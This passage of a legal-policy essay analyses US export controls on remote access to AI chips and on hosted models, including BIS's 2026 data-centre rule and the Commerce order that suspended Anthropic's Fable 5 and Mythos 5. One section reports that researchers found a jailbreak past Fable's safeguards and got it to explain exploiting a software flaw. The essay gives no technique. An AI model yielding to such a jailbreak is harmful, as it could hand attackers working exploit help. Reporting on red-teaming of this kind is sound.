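The House bill reached the Senate on 13 January 2026 and went to the Banking Committee, where it had made no further progress by June. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 29 June, the bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, proposed adding the House text to the annual defence bill.

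Press reports don't list the Remote Access Security Act among the chip measures in the negotiated defence bill of 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, lists only the three in its title. However, if Chris McGuire's reading of the negotiated text is right, the bill would require BIS to introduce licensing for remote access to AI chips, whereas the Act would only allow it to.

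### Does BIS already have the power?

Senator David McCormick, the lead sponsor of the Senate bill, has said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone uses advanced chips remotely to train AI models. On this view, Congress wouldn't be debating the bill if BIS could already act.

The inference is weak because legislators often propose bills to settle a doubt or push an agency to act, and courts usually give little weight to a later Congress's opinion of what an earlier law meant. Some of the bill's supporters make a more limited claim. Congressman Gabe Amo told the House that existing laws "do not explicitly cover" remote access, and IAPS says the bill would "clarify" BIS's authority.

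The advisory opinions don't settle the matter either. BIS wrote all three before Congress passed ECRA in 2018, so it can't have been interpreting that statute. It was explaining what the EAR's definition of an export meant at the time, and it can amend its own regulations within the limits of the law.

McCormick's statement is also too broad as a description of what BIS already does without the Remote Access Security Act. BIS claimed in May 2025 that it could require licences for some rentals with a known link to weapons or military intelligence. In January 2026 it made some chip licences for China depend on who would use the chips remotely, and under its November 2026 end-use control it considers the customers a data centre will serve.

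BIS's clearly established powers still leave a gap. They work best when BIS can attach a condition to a shipment of chips, or when there is a known link to a prohibited use. Neither is the case if a Chinese laboratory with no known military ties rents an American company's chips, which have never left Virginia. BIS might try to regulate that rental as an activity of an American company, since ECRA gives it power over some such activities. But the provider could cite the 2009 opinion and argue that Congress never put ordinary commercial services under export control. The Remote Access Security Act would largely remove that argument.

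## How do data-centre rules reach rented computing power?

BIS restricts rentals by regulating the chips, without calling the rentals exports. Under an interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026, a seller needs a licence to send chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS calls this "a logical extension of existing controls", because anyone selling the same chips directly to those companies already needed a licence.

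An interim final rule takes effect before the agency considers comments. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on ECRA to skip the usual notice. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, so some details may change. BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

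### A condition on the chips

The new end-use control, section 744.24 of the EAR, applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers of advanced computing items. Anyone making one needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the items will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country.

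The access can be direct or indirect, and the computing power can be provided "to or for" the company. If a Malaysian data centre rents chips to a reseller in Singapore, which rents them to a Chinese laboratory, the laboratory has indirect access. The word "for" probably covers a contractor that trains a model on the laboratory's behalf.

Knowing who the customer is and how much computing power it will get is enough for the rule to apply. Unlike the licence requirement in BIS's May 2025 statement, it doesn't depend on a known link to weapons or military intelligence. BIS reasons that a company with this much computing power could train or run models that help with weapons, cyberattacks or disinformation. The rule therefore also covers running models, which the 2025 statement didn't address.

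The rule doesn't contradict the old advisory opinions. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from an American law firm, says the rule "materially narrows" BIS's earlier position without entirely reversing it. That seems right, because the opinions were about whether a provider exports anything to its customer, while section 744.24 is about whether the provider may obtain the chips or put them to a new use. A Malaysian provider can still need a licence for its hardware even if it exports nothing to China when the laboratory logs in.

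The control covers chips and computers in ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090, the related ".z" entries, and associated software and technology, according to Morrison Foerster. It excludes high-bandwidth memory, which has its own paragraph in 3A090. The H20, which Nvidia designed to fall just under the 3A090 limits, also seems to be outside the control. If so, a data centre could rent any number of H20s to Chinese companies, unless BIS restricted them separately with an is-informed letter.

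### How much is "significant"?

BIS draws the line at 12,000,000 TPP, added up across chips. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,824, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 is about 758.3, so the 759th H100 crosses the threshold. Faster chips cross it sooner:

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Most chips within the threshold | Total TPP of 1,000 chips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 | 15.8 million |
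| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 573 | 20.9 million |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 36.0 million |

TPP measures speed, so the threshold concerns how much computing power customers can use at once, not how much they use over time. A laboratory with 758 H100s for a year would stay within the threshold, but one with 1,000 for a week would exceed it.

A laboratory willing to wait several months could train a useful model on 758 H100s without crossing the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. The same run would take about five months on 758 H100s. A laboratory trying to match the best models of 2026 would want far more chips.

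BIS hasn't made clear whether an operator has to add together the computing power it rents to different Chinese customers. Its introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity", which might mean that ten Chinese companies could each rent 700 H100s from the same data centre. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to computing power for "companies", which would mean that the ten had to share 758 H100s. The firm lists the threshold and how to add up computing power as key issues for industry to comment on. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious operator would count all its Chinese customers together.

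"Linked data centers" count as one data centre. Morrison Foerster describes them as sites that work together over a network as a single system, sharing resources and workloads and keeping copies of the same data. An operator therefore can't stay under the threshold by dividing its chips between two connected buildings. But if the laboratory rents 500 H100s from each of two unrelated providers, each supplies only 7.9 million TPP, and the providers may not know about each other.

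Splitting the chips like this is awkward for training, because the chips have to exchange intermediate results constantly and a slow connection holds up the whole run. It's much less of a problem for running a finished model, since each group of chips can hold its own copy and answer its own prompts. The threshold is therefore better at restricting large training runs than at limiting how many users a Chinese company can serve. (If the laboratory did connect the two groups for a single training run, BIS might argue that it had linked the data centres itself.)

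### When the customers change after the sale

An exporter might sell chips in good faith to a data centre that has no Chinese customers but signs one a year later. Section 744.24 covers this too, because the change counts as an in-country transfer, so the operator can need a licence even if the chips never move. BIS puts the duty on the data centre's owner or operator, or on whoever else makes the transfer. Morrison Foerster notes that the duty applies whether or not that person took part in the original sale. A company that bought its chips second-hand therefore has the same duty.

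This is as close as the rule comes to regulating the rental itself. An operator could object that it is still using the chips to provide computing power, as before, and that the customer never takes possession of them. BIS can reply that its end-use controls have always depended on whom an item serves. The objection would be stronger if BIS claimed that the customer's login was an export, but it doesn't.

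The rule also removes the de minimis allowance for foreign-made products, which normally fall outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up only a small share of their value, usually no more than 25%. Morrison Foerster describes section 744.24 as a "see-through" provision, because American-origin chips remain covered inside a foreign product. If a foreign manufacturer knows that a data-centre system will serve Chinese customers above the threshold, the licence requirement therefore applies even if the chips are only a small share of the system's value.

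### The exception for recommender systems

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show each person, because it decided that they don't pose the same threat to national security. To qualify, customers must use the access only for this purpose, and the exemption comes with reporting requirements, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

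The exemption is the weakest part of the design because it depends on what the chips are doing, which a provider may be unable to see. The rest of the test depends on who the customer is and how many chips it rents. The same chip can rank videos and later train a language model, and a company such as ByteDance does both kinds of work. A provider would have to start monitoring how customers use the chips or trust what they say.

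### Services that existed before the rule

The data centres that were already supplying more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Applying by then isn't enough. Operators that miss the deadline and carry on will "face future export restrictions". The exemption for recommender systems appears to apply here too.

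The threat is indirect, possibly because an operator that keeps serving an existing customer isn't exporting, reexporting or transferring anything. BIS may have no new transaction to punish, but it can still refuse the operator its next shipment of chips.

The rule also contains what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. If those arrangements were lawful, the operators need a licence only to continue them. If they weren't, operators and suppliers might owe penalties for past business.

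Whether a supplier needed a licence may depend on who owned the data centre. If a Chinese company owned it, the supplier needed a licence wherever the building was, and BIS says this has applied since November 2023. Asia Times reports that many Chinese companies rushed to build capacity in Singapore and Malaysia after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. BIS's position gives it a fairly strong case against those companies' suppliers, although the confusion over the Diffusion Rule might help the suppliers.

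The case is much weaker if the data centre belonged to somebody else and only rented computing power to Chinese companies. Wiley's lawyers write that US export controls did not bar this before November 2026, and BIS had told providers in letters that supplying computing power wasn't an export. The exception would be a customer with a known link to weapons or military intelligence. Operators in this position must now decide whether to apply for a licence, which would mean describing their existing Chinese business to an agency that may think it was illegal.

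### Five countries with their own licence requirement

Separately, BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The requirement has no threshold and applies even if the buyer has no Chinese customers, so a supplier needs a licence to sell a single H100 to a Malaysian university. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and BIS says it will consider import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion.

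The requirement makes up for a weakness in section 744.24, which applies only if somebody knows, or ought to know, about the Chinese customers. For these five countries, BIS can examine a sale before the chips leave, whether or not the seller suspects anything.

Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, as long as the exporter reports the sales. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, who must wait for a licence to buy the same chips. But the exemption covers only the country requirement, so an American company's data centre in Malaysia still comes under section 744.24 if it supplies Chinese customers above the threshold.

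The same rule formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement, and restores the older requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so a chip shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data centre is still subject to the EAR. Shipments already on their way have a conditional 30-day grace period.

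Chip sellers quickly went further than the rule required. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays a CNBC report that sellers told neoclouds, which rent out AI computing power, that they would get no chips if *any* of the capacity went to Chinese companies. Nvidia's earlier policy was to refuse customers that rented more than half their chips to Chinese companies. The sellers' caution is understandable, since a seller can't easily check whether a customer's customers have crossed 12,000,000 TPP, and a flat ban makes that check unnecessary.

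Owners have since put thousands of B300s, a newer chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, up for sale, and Stan reports that B300 rental prices fell about 7% in a month. One month of prices is weak evidence, and the rule was in force for only the last week of that month. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that the three companies are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba also warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad.

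### Data centres inside the United States

It is unclear whether section 744.24 also covers data centres in the United States. BIS mostly refers to "overseas" or "foreign" data centres, and its announcement mentions "data centers in third countries". But BIS describes the licence requirement as covering data centres "wherever located", which could be read to include American ones.

But "wherever located" most likely means anywhere abroad, not just in the five named countries. The licence requirement applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and under the EAR's definitions the item ends up in a foreign country in each case. The requirement therefore doesn't cover selling chips from a warehouse in Texas to a data centre in Virginia, or bringing them to Virginia from Taiwan.

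A data centre in the United States appears to fall outside section 744.24, however many chips it rents to Chinese companies. But if an operator links sites in Virginia and Malaysia, the chips in Virginia might count towards the threshold when it orders more for Malaysia.

Treating data centres in Virginia and Malaysia differently is defensible, because American courts and agencies can reach a provider in Virginia directly, and chips are harder to smuggle to China from there. But BIS's stated aim is to make it harder for these companies to train advanced models, and location shouldn't matter for that aim, since a training run produces the same weights in either place. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS cover both.

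### Approving data centres and identifying customers

BIS could already review a data centre as a whole instead of one transaction at a time. In October 2024, its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created a status for trusted data centres in specified countries. Once BIS has approved an operator, exporters can ship it advanced chips under a general authorisation, without applying for individual licences. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country's government must also assure the United States that the technology will be safe and secure.

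The AI Diffusion Rule would have split this status in two. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes a "universal" version for companies from the United States and 18 allied countries, with limits on where they could put their computing power, and a "national" version for companies from most other places. The original programme began in 2024, before the Diffusion Rule, so rescinding the rule did not necessarily end it.

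Validated status suits large operators that want a steady supply of chips and are willing to be inspected. It lets BIS review an operator's security before the chips arrive, which section 744.24 doesn't guarantee. But the status is voluntary, and when BIS approves an operator, it learns little about the customers that operator will sign later.

Customer-identification rules apply to cloud accounts instead of chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud infrastructure providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department based the proposal on the president's emergency powers, so it didn't need to argue that computing power was an export.

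The proposal would have applied to data centres in the United States, while section 744.24 doesn't seem to. The government would mainly have learned who was renting computing power, though the department could also have restricted some foreign accounts. The proposal doesn't appear to have become a binding rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting duty, and in 2026 the advocacy group FDD Action was still calling for cloud providers to be required to verify their customers.

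Such a duty would also help BIS enforce the November rule against American companies that run data centres abroad, because a provider can't tell whether it has crossed the threshold without knowing who ultimately owns its customers. The duty would help less with a Malaysian operator that buys its own chips and isn't reselling an American company's service.

### Renting 1,000 chips in Malaysia or Virginia

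Suppose the Chinese laboratory wants to rent 1,000 H200s in Malaysia. Together they have a TPP of 15.8 million, which is above the threshold, so somebody will need a licence. If the operator still has to buy the chips, the supplier needs the licence once it knows about the laboratory. The supplier must also meet the separate requirement for Malaysia unless the operator is American. If the operator already has the chips and wants to switch them from another customer to the laboratory, the operator needs the licence. If it was already renting them to the laboratory before the rule, it has until 17 February 2027.

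BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case, but would apply a presumption of denial if the laboratory's own Malaysian subsidiary bought the same chips. The laboratory could also avoid this licence requirement by renting 750 H200s instead of 1,000, if the operator had no other Chinese customers to count. A bigger problem may be finding an operator whose chip supplier allows it to serve any Chinese customers.

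The laboratory could rent the same 1,000 H200s in Virginia, or 10,000, without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24. The provider might still need a licence under older rules if it knew the work would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

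## Is answering a prompt an export?

If renting 1,000 chips in Virginia isn't an export, sending prompts to a model there would seem even less like one, because the user receives only answers. Yet in June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person, anywhere in the world, to use two hosted models. It withdrew the requirement 18 days later, before any court had decided whether it was lawful.

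### From the first letter to the last

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against dangerous requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

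On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. BIS had used the same tool to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, required Anthropic to get a licence before it exported, reexported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restriction.

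The requirement applied to foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes his second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable stayed restricted, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to general use the next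 day.

### What each side says happened

The dispute began when Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Most of the government's account comes from David Sacks, who had by then left his job advising the White House on AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that, according to Sacks, the government asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a reluctant last resort.

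Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, gives a very different account. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had exposed a few minor, already known flaws. It warned that recalling models on such grounds would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and found that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable to show how an attacker could exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

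If those tests are right, keeping Fable from foreigners denied them very little. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result, but the government published no evidence contradicting them. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also stops harmless requests more often.

Anthropic reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That is awkward for the department, because a senior official later pointed Congress to CAISI when asked who had assessed the risk. CAISI's praise is still compatible with there being a risk, because even very strong safeguards can have a hole that matters when the model is this capable.

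### Is the model a controlled item?

Even if the danger was real, Commerce needed a legal basis for the order. The model had to be an item Commerce could regulate, a user's access had to count as exporting or releasing that item, and the provisions Lutnick cited had to support a worldwide restriction.

An is-informed letter can cover any item subject to the EAR, even one that isn't on the Commerce Control List. American-made software and technology are generally subject to the EAR. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers model weights the clearest fit, because they are the technology itself.

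Lutnick's letter named the models and not their weights. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note from the American law firm Mayer Brown, says Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. The firm points out that "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and that Lutnick didn't identify any such item. The EAR's definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but it wasn't written with AI in mind.

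This objection may be too strict. A working model consists largely of its weights and the software that runs them, and Commerce could say that it used the product's name for the whole package. But that reading creates a problem for the next step of the argument, because Anthropic's customers never receive the package.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exemption for published software. That seems a poor defence if the item is the weights, since Anthropic hasn't let the public download them. The defence is stronger if the government treats access as a release, because Anthropic would then have already released the model to an enormous number of people. Commerce could still reply that the exemption requires recipients to be free to pass the software on, and that these people weren't.

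The essay also argues that Commerce is unlikely to have used a control-list number for the models, because BIS had abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, which created one. That number, 4E091, was still in the regulations in June, but BIS wasn't enforcing the rule. The number also covered model weights, which most users never receive.

### Does a user's access count as a release?

According to the Harvard essay, the letter targeted both sending the model out of the United States and releasing it to a foreign person. The two need separate arguments. When somebody in Toronto sends Fable a prompt, an answer crosses the border but the model stays on its server. Under BIS's old opinions on cloud services, this isn't an export. The 2014 opinion, which concerned controlled software, is especially close to this case.

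A deemed export to a Canadian living in California requires a release, even though nothing has to cross a border. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" isn't necessarily a release, and that "potential access" to technology isn't a release because it doesn't reveal the technology.

This protects, for example, an employer whose foreign network administrator could open a controlled file but never does. A Fable user has even less access, since no ordinary prompt opens the weights file or shows the user the model's source code or internal design. The Harvard essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat answering a prompt as a release of the model, and that seems right given the wording of the rules.

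Commerce's best reply is probably distillation, which Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of using on its models. If enough answers let a rival reproduce a model's abilities, one could argue that Anthropic is giving the model away in small pieces. (How well distillation works in practice is a separate question.)

The Harvard essay compares answering prompts to handing over ordinary software. Under the deemed-export rule, handing over machine-executable object code is not a release, even though an engineer can sometimes, slowly and with difficulty, reconstruct something like the source code from it. The essay argues that answering prompts likewise shouldn't count as a release just because distillation is possible.

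The comparison is limited because BIS expressly exempted object code and has never done the same for a model's answers. The exemption also covers only sharing with foreign people inside the United States, because emailing object code to Toronto still exports software. But the comparison does show that the EAR don't treat everything a skilled recipient could work out as something the sender has released.

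The risk of distillation is also a poor justification for this order. Distillation produces a new model with different weights, so the rival never obtains the original. Because it takes a very large number of prompts, the risk might justify limits on bulk use or on particular customers, but it is a much weaker reason to stop a nurse in Toronto from asking one question.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both see the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that Congress thinks BIS lacks this power. The bill is weak evidence here for the same reason as with rented chips, and the existing definition of a release provides a better argument.

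In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a powerful AI model is the kind of thing they exist for. On this reading, officials who fear that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous capabilities should stop the deemed export first and argue about the technical details later. This is a sensible reason to act quickly if access is an export, but it doesn't help show that access is one.

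### Could the answers themselves be technology?

Rozenshtein suggests a theory that avoids most of these difficulties. If Fable gave somebody the information needed to develop controlled software for cyberattacks, the answer itself might count as technology. Anthropic would clearly have released it, because the user would have it on the screen.

The theory fits the government's stated worry, which was about what Fable might tell people, not about theft of its weights. It also treats AI like other sources of information. An American engineer who emails controlled technical data to a foreign customer has exported it, and it would be strange if a company could avoid the rule by having a model write the email.

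But the theory covers far less than the June order did. Most of what people ask a model to do, such as translating a menu, has nothing to do with items on the Commerce Control List, and an answer that only repeats published information would generally fall outside the EAR. Rozenshtein writes that to justify banning all answers because some are dangerous, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards weren't good enough to separate the two. The dispute was about whether those safeguards were good enough.

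The Harvard essay adds that Lutnick's letter doesn't mention individual answers or identify which controlled items they might help somebody build. It also argues that answers the model hasn't written yet give at most potential access, which BIS had said isn't a release. Commerce could respond that a licence requirement always concerns future exports. But it would still need to describe those exports, and Lutnick described only the models.

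Mayer Brown thinks the order may have been an attempt to deal with dangerous cyber capabilities rather than a claim of power over AI models in general. If so, an order about particular kinds of cyber assistance would have been easier to defend. On the broader reading, companies could need licences to let foreign employees help run AI systems, or to provide almost any AI service to foreign customers.

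### Can a military-intelligence rule cover everyone?

Even if Commerce could show that each login was an export, Lutnick would still have needed authority to impose a restriction on every foreign person. He cited two provisions, and neither fits well.

Section 744.22 of the EAR restricts exports that support military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It lets BIS tell a company that specific exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence there. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about this risk, but says there is no precedent for using such a concern to require licences for all foreign people, whatever their country or purpose.

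One possible defence rests on diversion, which means that goods end up somewhere other than their stated destination. An account is easier to divert than a crate of chips, because someone in Berlin can send a password or an answer to Moscow in seconds. If Anthropic can't tell who is using an account, a country-by-country restriction might achieve little.

This reasoning has no obvious limit. An American can forward an answer to Moscow just as easily, yet the letter didn't stop Anthropic from serving Americans at home. It also barred a Canadian engineer at Anthropic from working on the model, even though her employer knew who she was. Rozenshtein warns that a control on the weights could keep out some of the people needed to fix the security problem. Lutnick implicitly accepted part of this objection two weeks later, when he exempted Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos.

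Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* compares the order with earlier is-informed letters and calls the order's breadth unprecedented. Commerce has regularly used such letters to require licences for sales of semiconductors, or the equipment for making them, to particular Chinese customers, often as a first step towards public restrictions on those customers.

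The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of ECRA. It allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and a new AI model fits it much more naturally than it fits the military-intelligence rule. Unlike section 744.22, it doesn't limit Commerce to a short list of countries. But Commerce may first have to identify something as an emerging technology through a process that involves other departments and public notice. Four members of Congress asked Lutnick about this and cited the part of the statute that they believed required it.

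Properly identifying an emerging technology wouldn't solve the earlier problem. The provision lets Commerce control exports of the technology, but it doesn't define remote use as an export.

The Harvard essay also finds problems with using the Treasury's sanctions powers, even though they cover services and the Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia. The statute behind those sanctions doesn't let the president restrict "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. An existing emergency order on information technology deals with foreign adversaries and with imports, so it would be an odd basis for stopping an American company from serving Canadians.

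### Questions from Congress

Two House Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two House Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) lists their 12 questions. They asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding and the technical evaluations behind it. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, including open-weight models that remained unrestricted, and whether Commerce had given Anthropic the evidence and a chance to fix the problem before acting.

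Some critics suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a "supply chain risk". Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities, and that the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. Neither fact proves that motive, but a published standard would have made the suspicion easier to dismiss.

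Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, answered questions at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing on 14 July. S&P Global (2026) reports that Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked him about press reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the order. Kessler wouldn't confirm them. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that the government had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. When she asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged elsewhere in the Commerce Department and named CAISI.

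Kessler also said that other departments hadn't reviewed the order and didn't have to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS doesn't need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. That answers part of the congressmen's question and may be a good defence of a letter under section 744.22, but it doesn't settle what Commerce must do before it controls an emerging technology under ECRA.

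Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

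Legion LegalTech, a start-up that makes litigation software, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The company, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, said Fable was integral to its product. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's main claims that the order exceeded ECRA and the statute behind the Treasury's sanctions, and that it violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. The complaint also raised free-speech issues. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and suspend it in the meantime.

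The export-law claim was strong on the definition of a release, for the reasons above. The procedural claim was probably harder to win, because ECRA exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on judicial review. Legion's best chance would have been to show that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the statute.

The court never decided the case, because Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued and Legion dropped the suit once access returned. One of Legion's lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Another customer could bring the same arguments against a new order. But if that order also lasts less than three weeks, the case may also end without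 a ruling, and companies will still have lost access.

### The licensing system that isn't called one

Ten days before the first letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for the most advanced models. According to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask the government whether a model is covered, and can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the order focuses on cyber capabilities and expressly says it creates no mandatory licensing.

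The letter to Anthropic changed what "voluntary" meant in practice. On 26 June, the day Commerce partly relaxed its restrictions on Anthropic, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it limited the launch at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked Kessler at the July hearing whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the executive order's route. His answer is hard to reconcile with that route being voluntary.

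In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the letter, OpenAI's limited launch and the later approval together amount to a de facto licensing system, though no single step created it. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. His main worry is that officials can favour some companies without anyone finding out, because the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it.

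The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That last question could matter to allies, whose own testers may want to examine a model before its release.

"Licensing" fairly describes how companies have behaved, but not their legal position. A company that applies for an ordinary export licence knows which rule applies and can reply if BIS plans to refuse. The informal system has no published equivalent. On the other hand, OpenAI could in principle have launched GPT-5.6 without permission, and the government would then have needed legal power to stop it. If the government had relied on another letter like Anthropic's, a court might well have struck it down. Developers may not want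 to test this, since a new product could be off the market for weeks even if their lawsuit succeeded.

Kessler suggested that more formal rules may follow. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he described the June restrictions as a step towards objective standards across the government. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could set such standards under the existing regulations by publishing technical thresholds through ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items it wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. Developers would then know in advance which models were affected. That would remove much of the suspicion of favouritism, but BIS would still have to explain why answering a prompt exports the model.

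### Can the laboratory send prompts?

If the Chinese laboratory opens an account with an American company and sends prompts to a model in Virginia, the company ordinarily doesn't need a licence under the EAR. The company keeps the model and sends back only answers. Under BIS's long-standing view of cloud services, sending back answers is not an export of the software that produced them. The June letter doesn't change this, because it applied to one company and two models, and Commerce has withdrawn it.

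The provider would need to be more careful if it knew that the laboratory was working for Chinese military intelligence or on weapons of mass destruction, since BIS has separate powers over support for those activities. The provider could also export technology through a particular answer, such as one that gave the laboratory non-public information necessary for making a controlled item. That would not make every answer the model gives an export.

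Even so, the laboratory's access is less secure than it appears from the law alone. The provider can close the account for its own reasons, and the government can ask the provider to limit a new model to approved partners. BIS could also send another is-informed letter. The provider would have good arguments against the letter, but so did Anthropic, which still switched its models off within hours.

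## When are model weights a controlled item, and what does publishing them change?

Someone who downloads a model's weights receives the whole file, so it is much easier to tell whether an export has occurred than it is with prompts. An American company that emails the file to Shanghai has exported it, as long as the file is an "item" under the EAR. Whether the company needs a licence depends on how BIS classifies the file and whether the public can already get it.

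BIS never enforced ECCN 4E091, the only control-list number it has given to the weights of advanced models. Its details still matter because anyone who writes a new control on weights will face the same problems.

### Software, technology or neither

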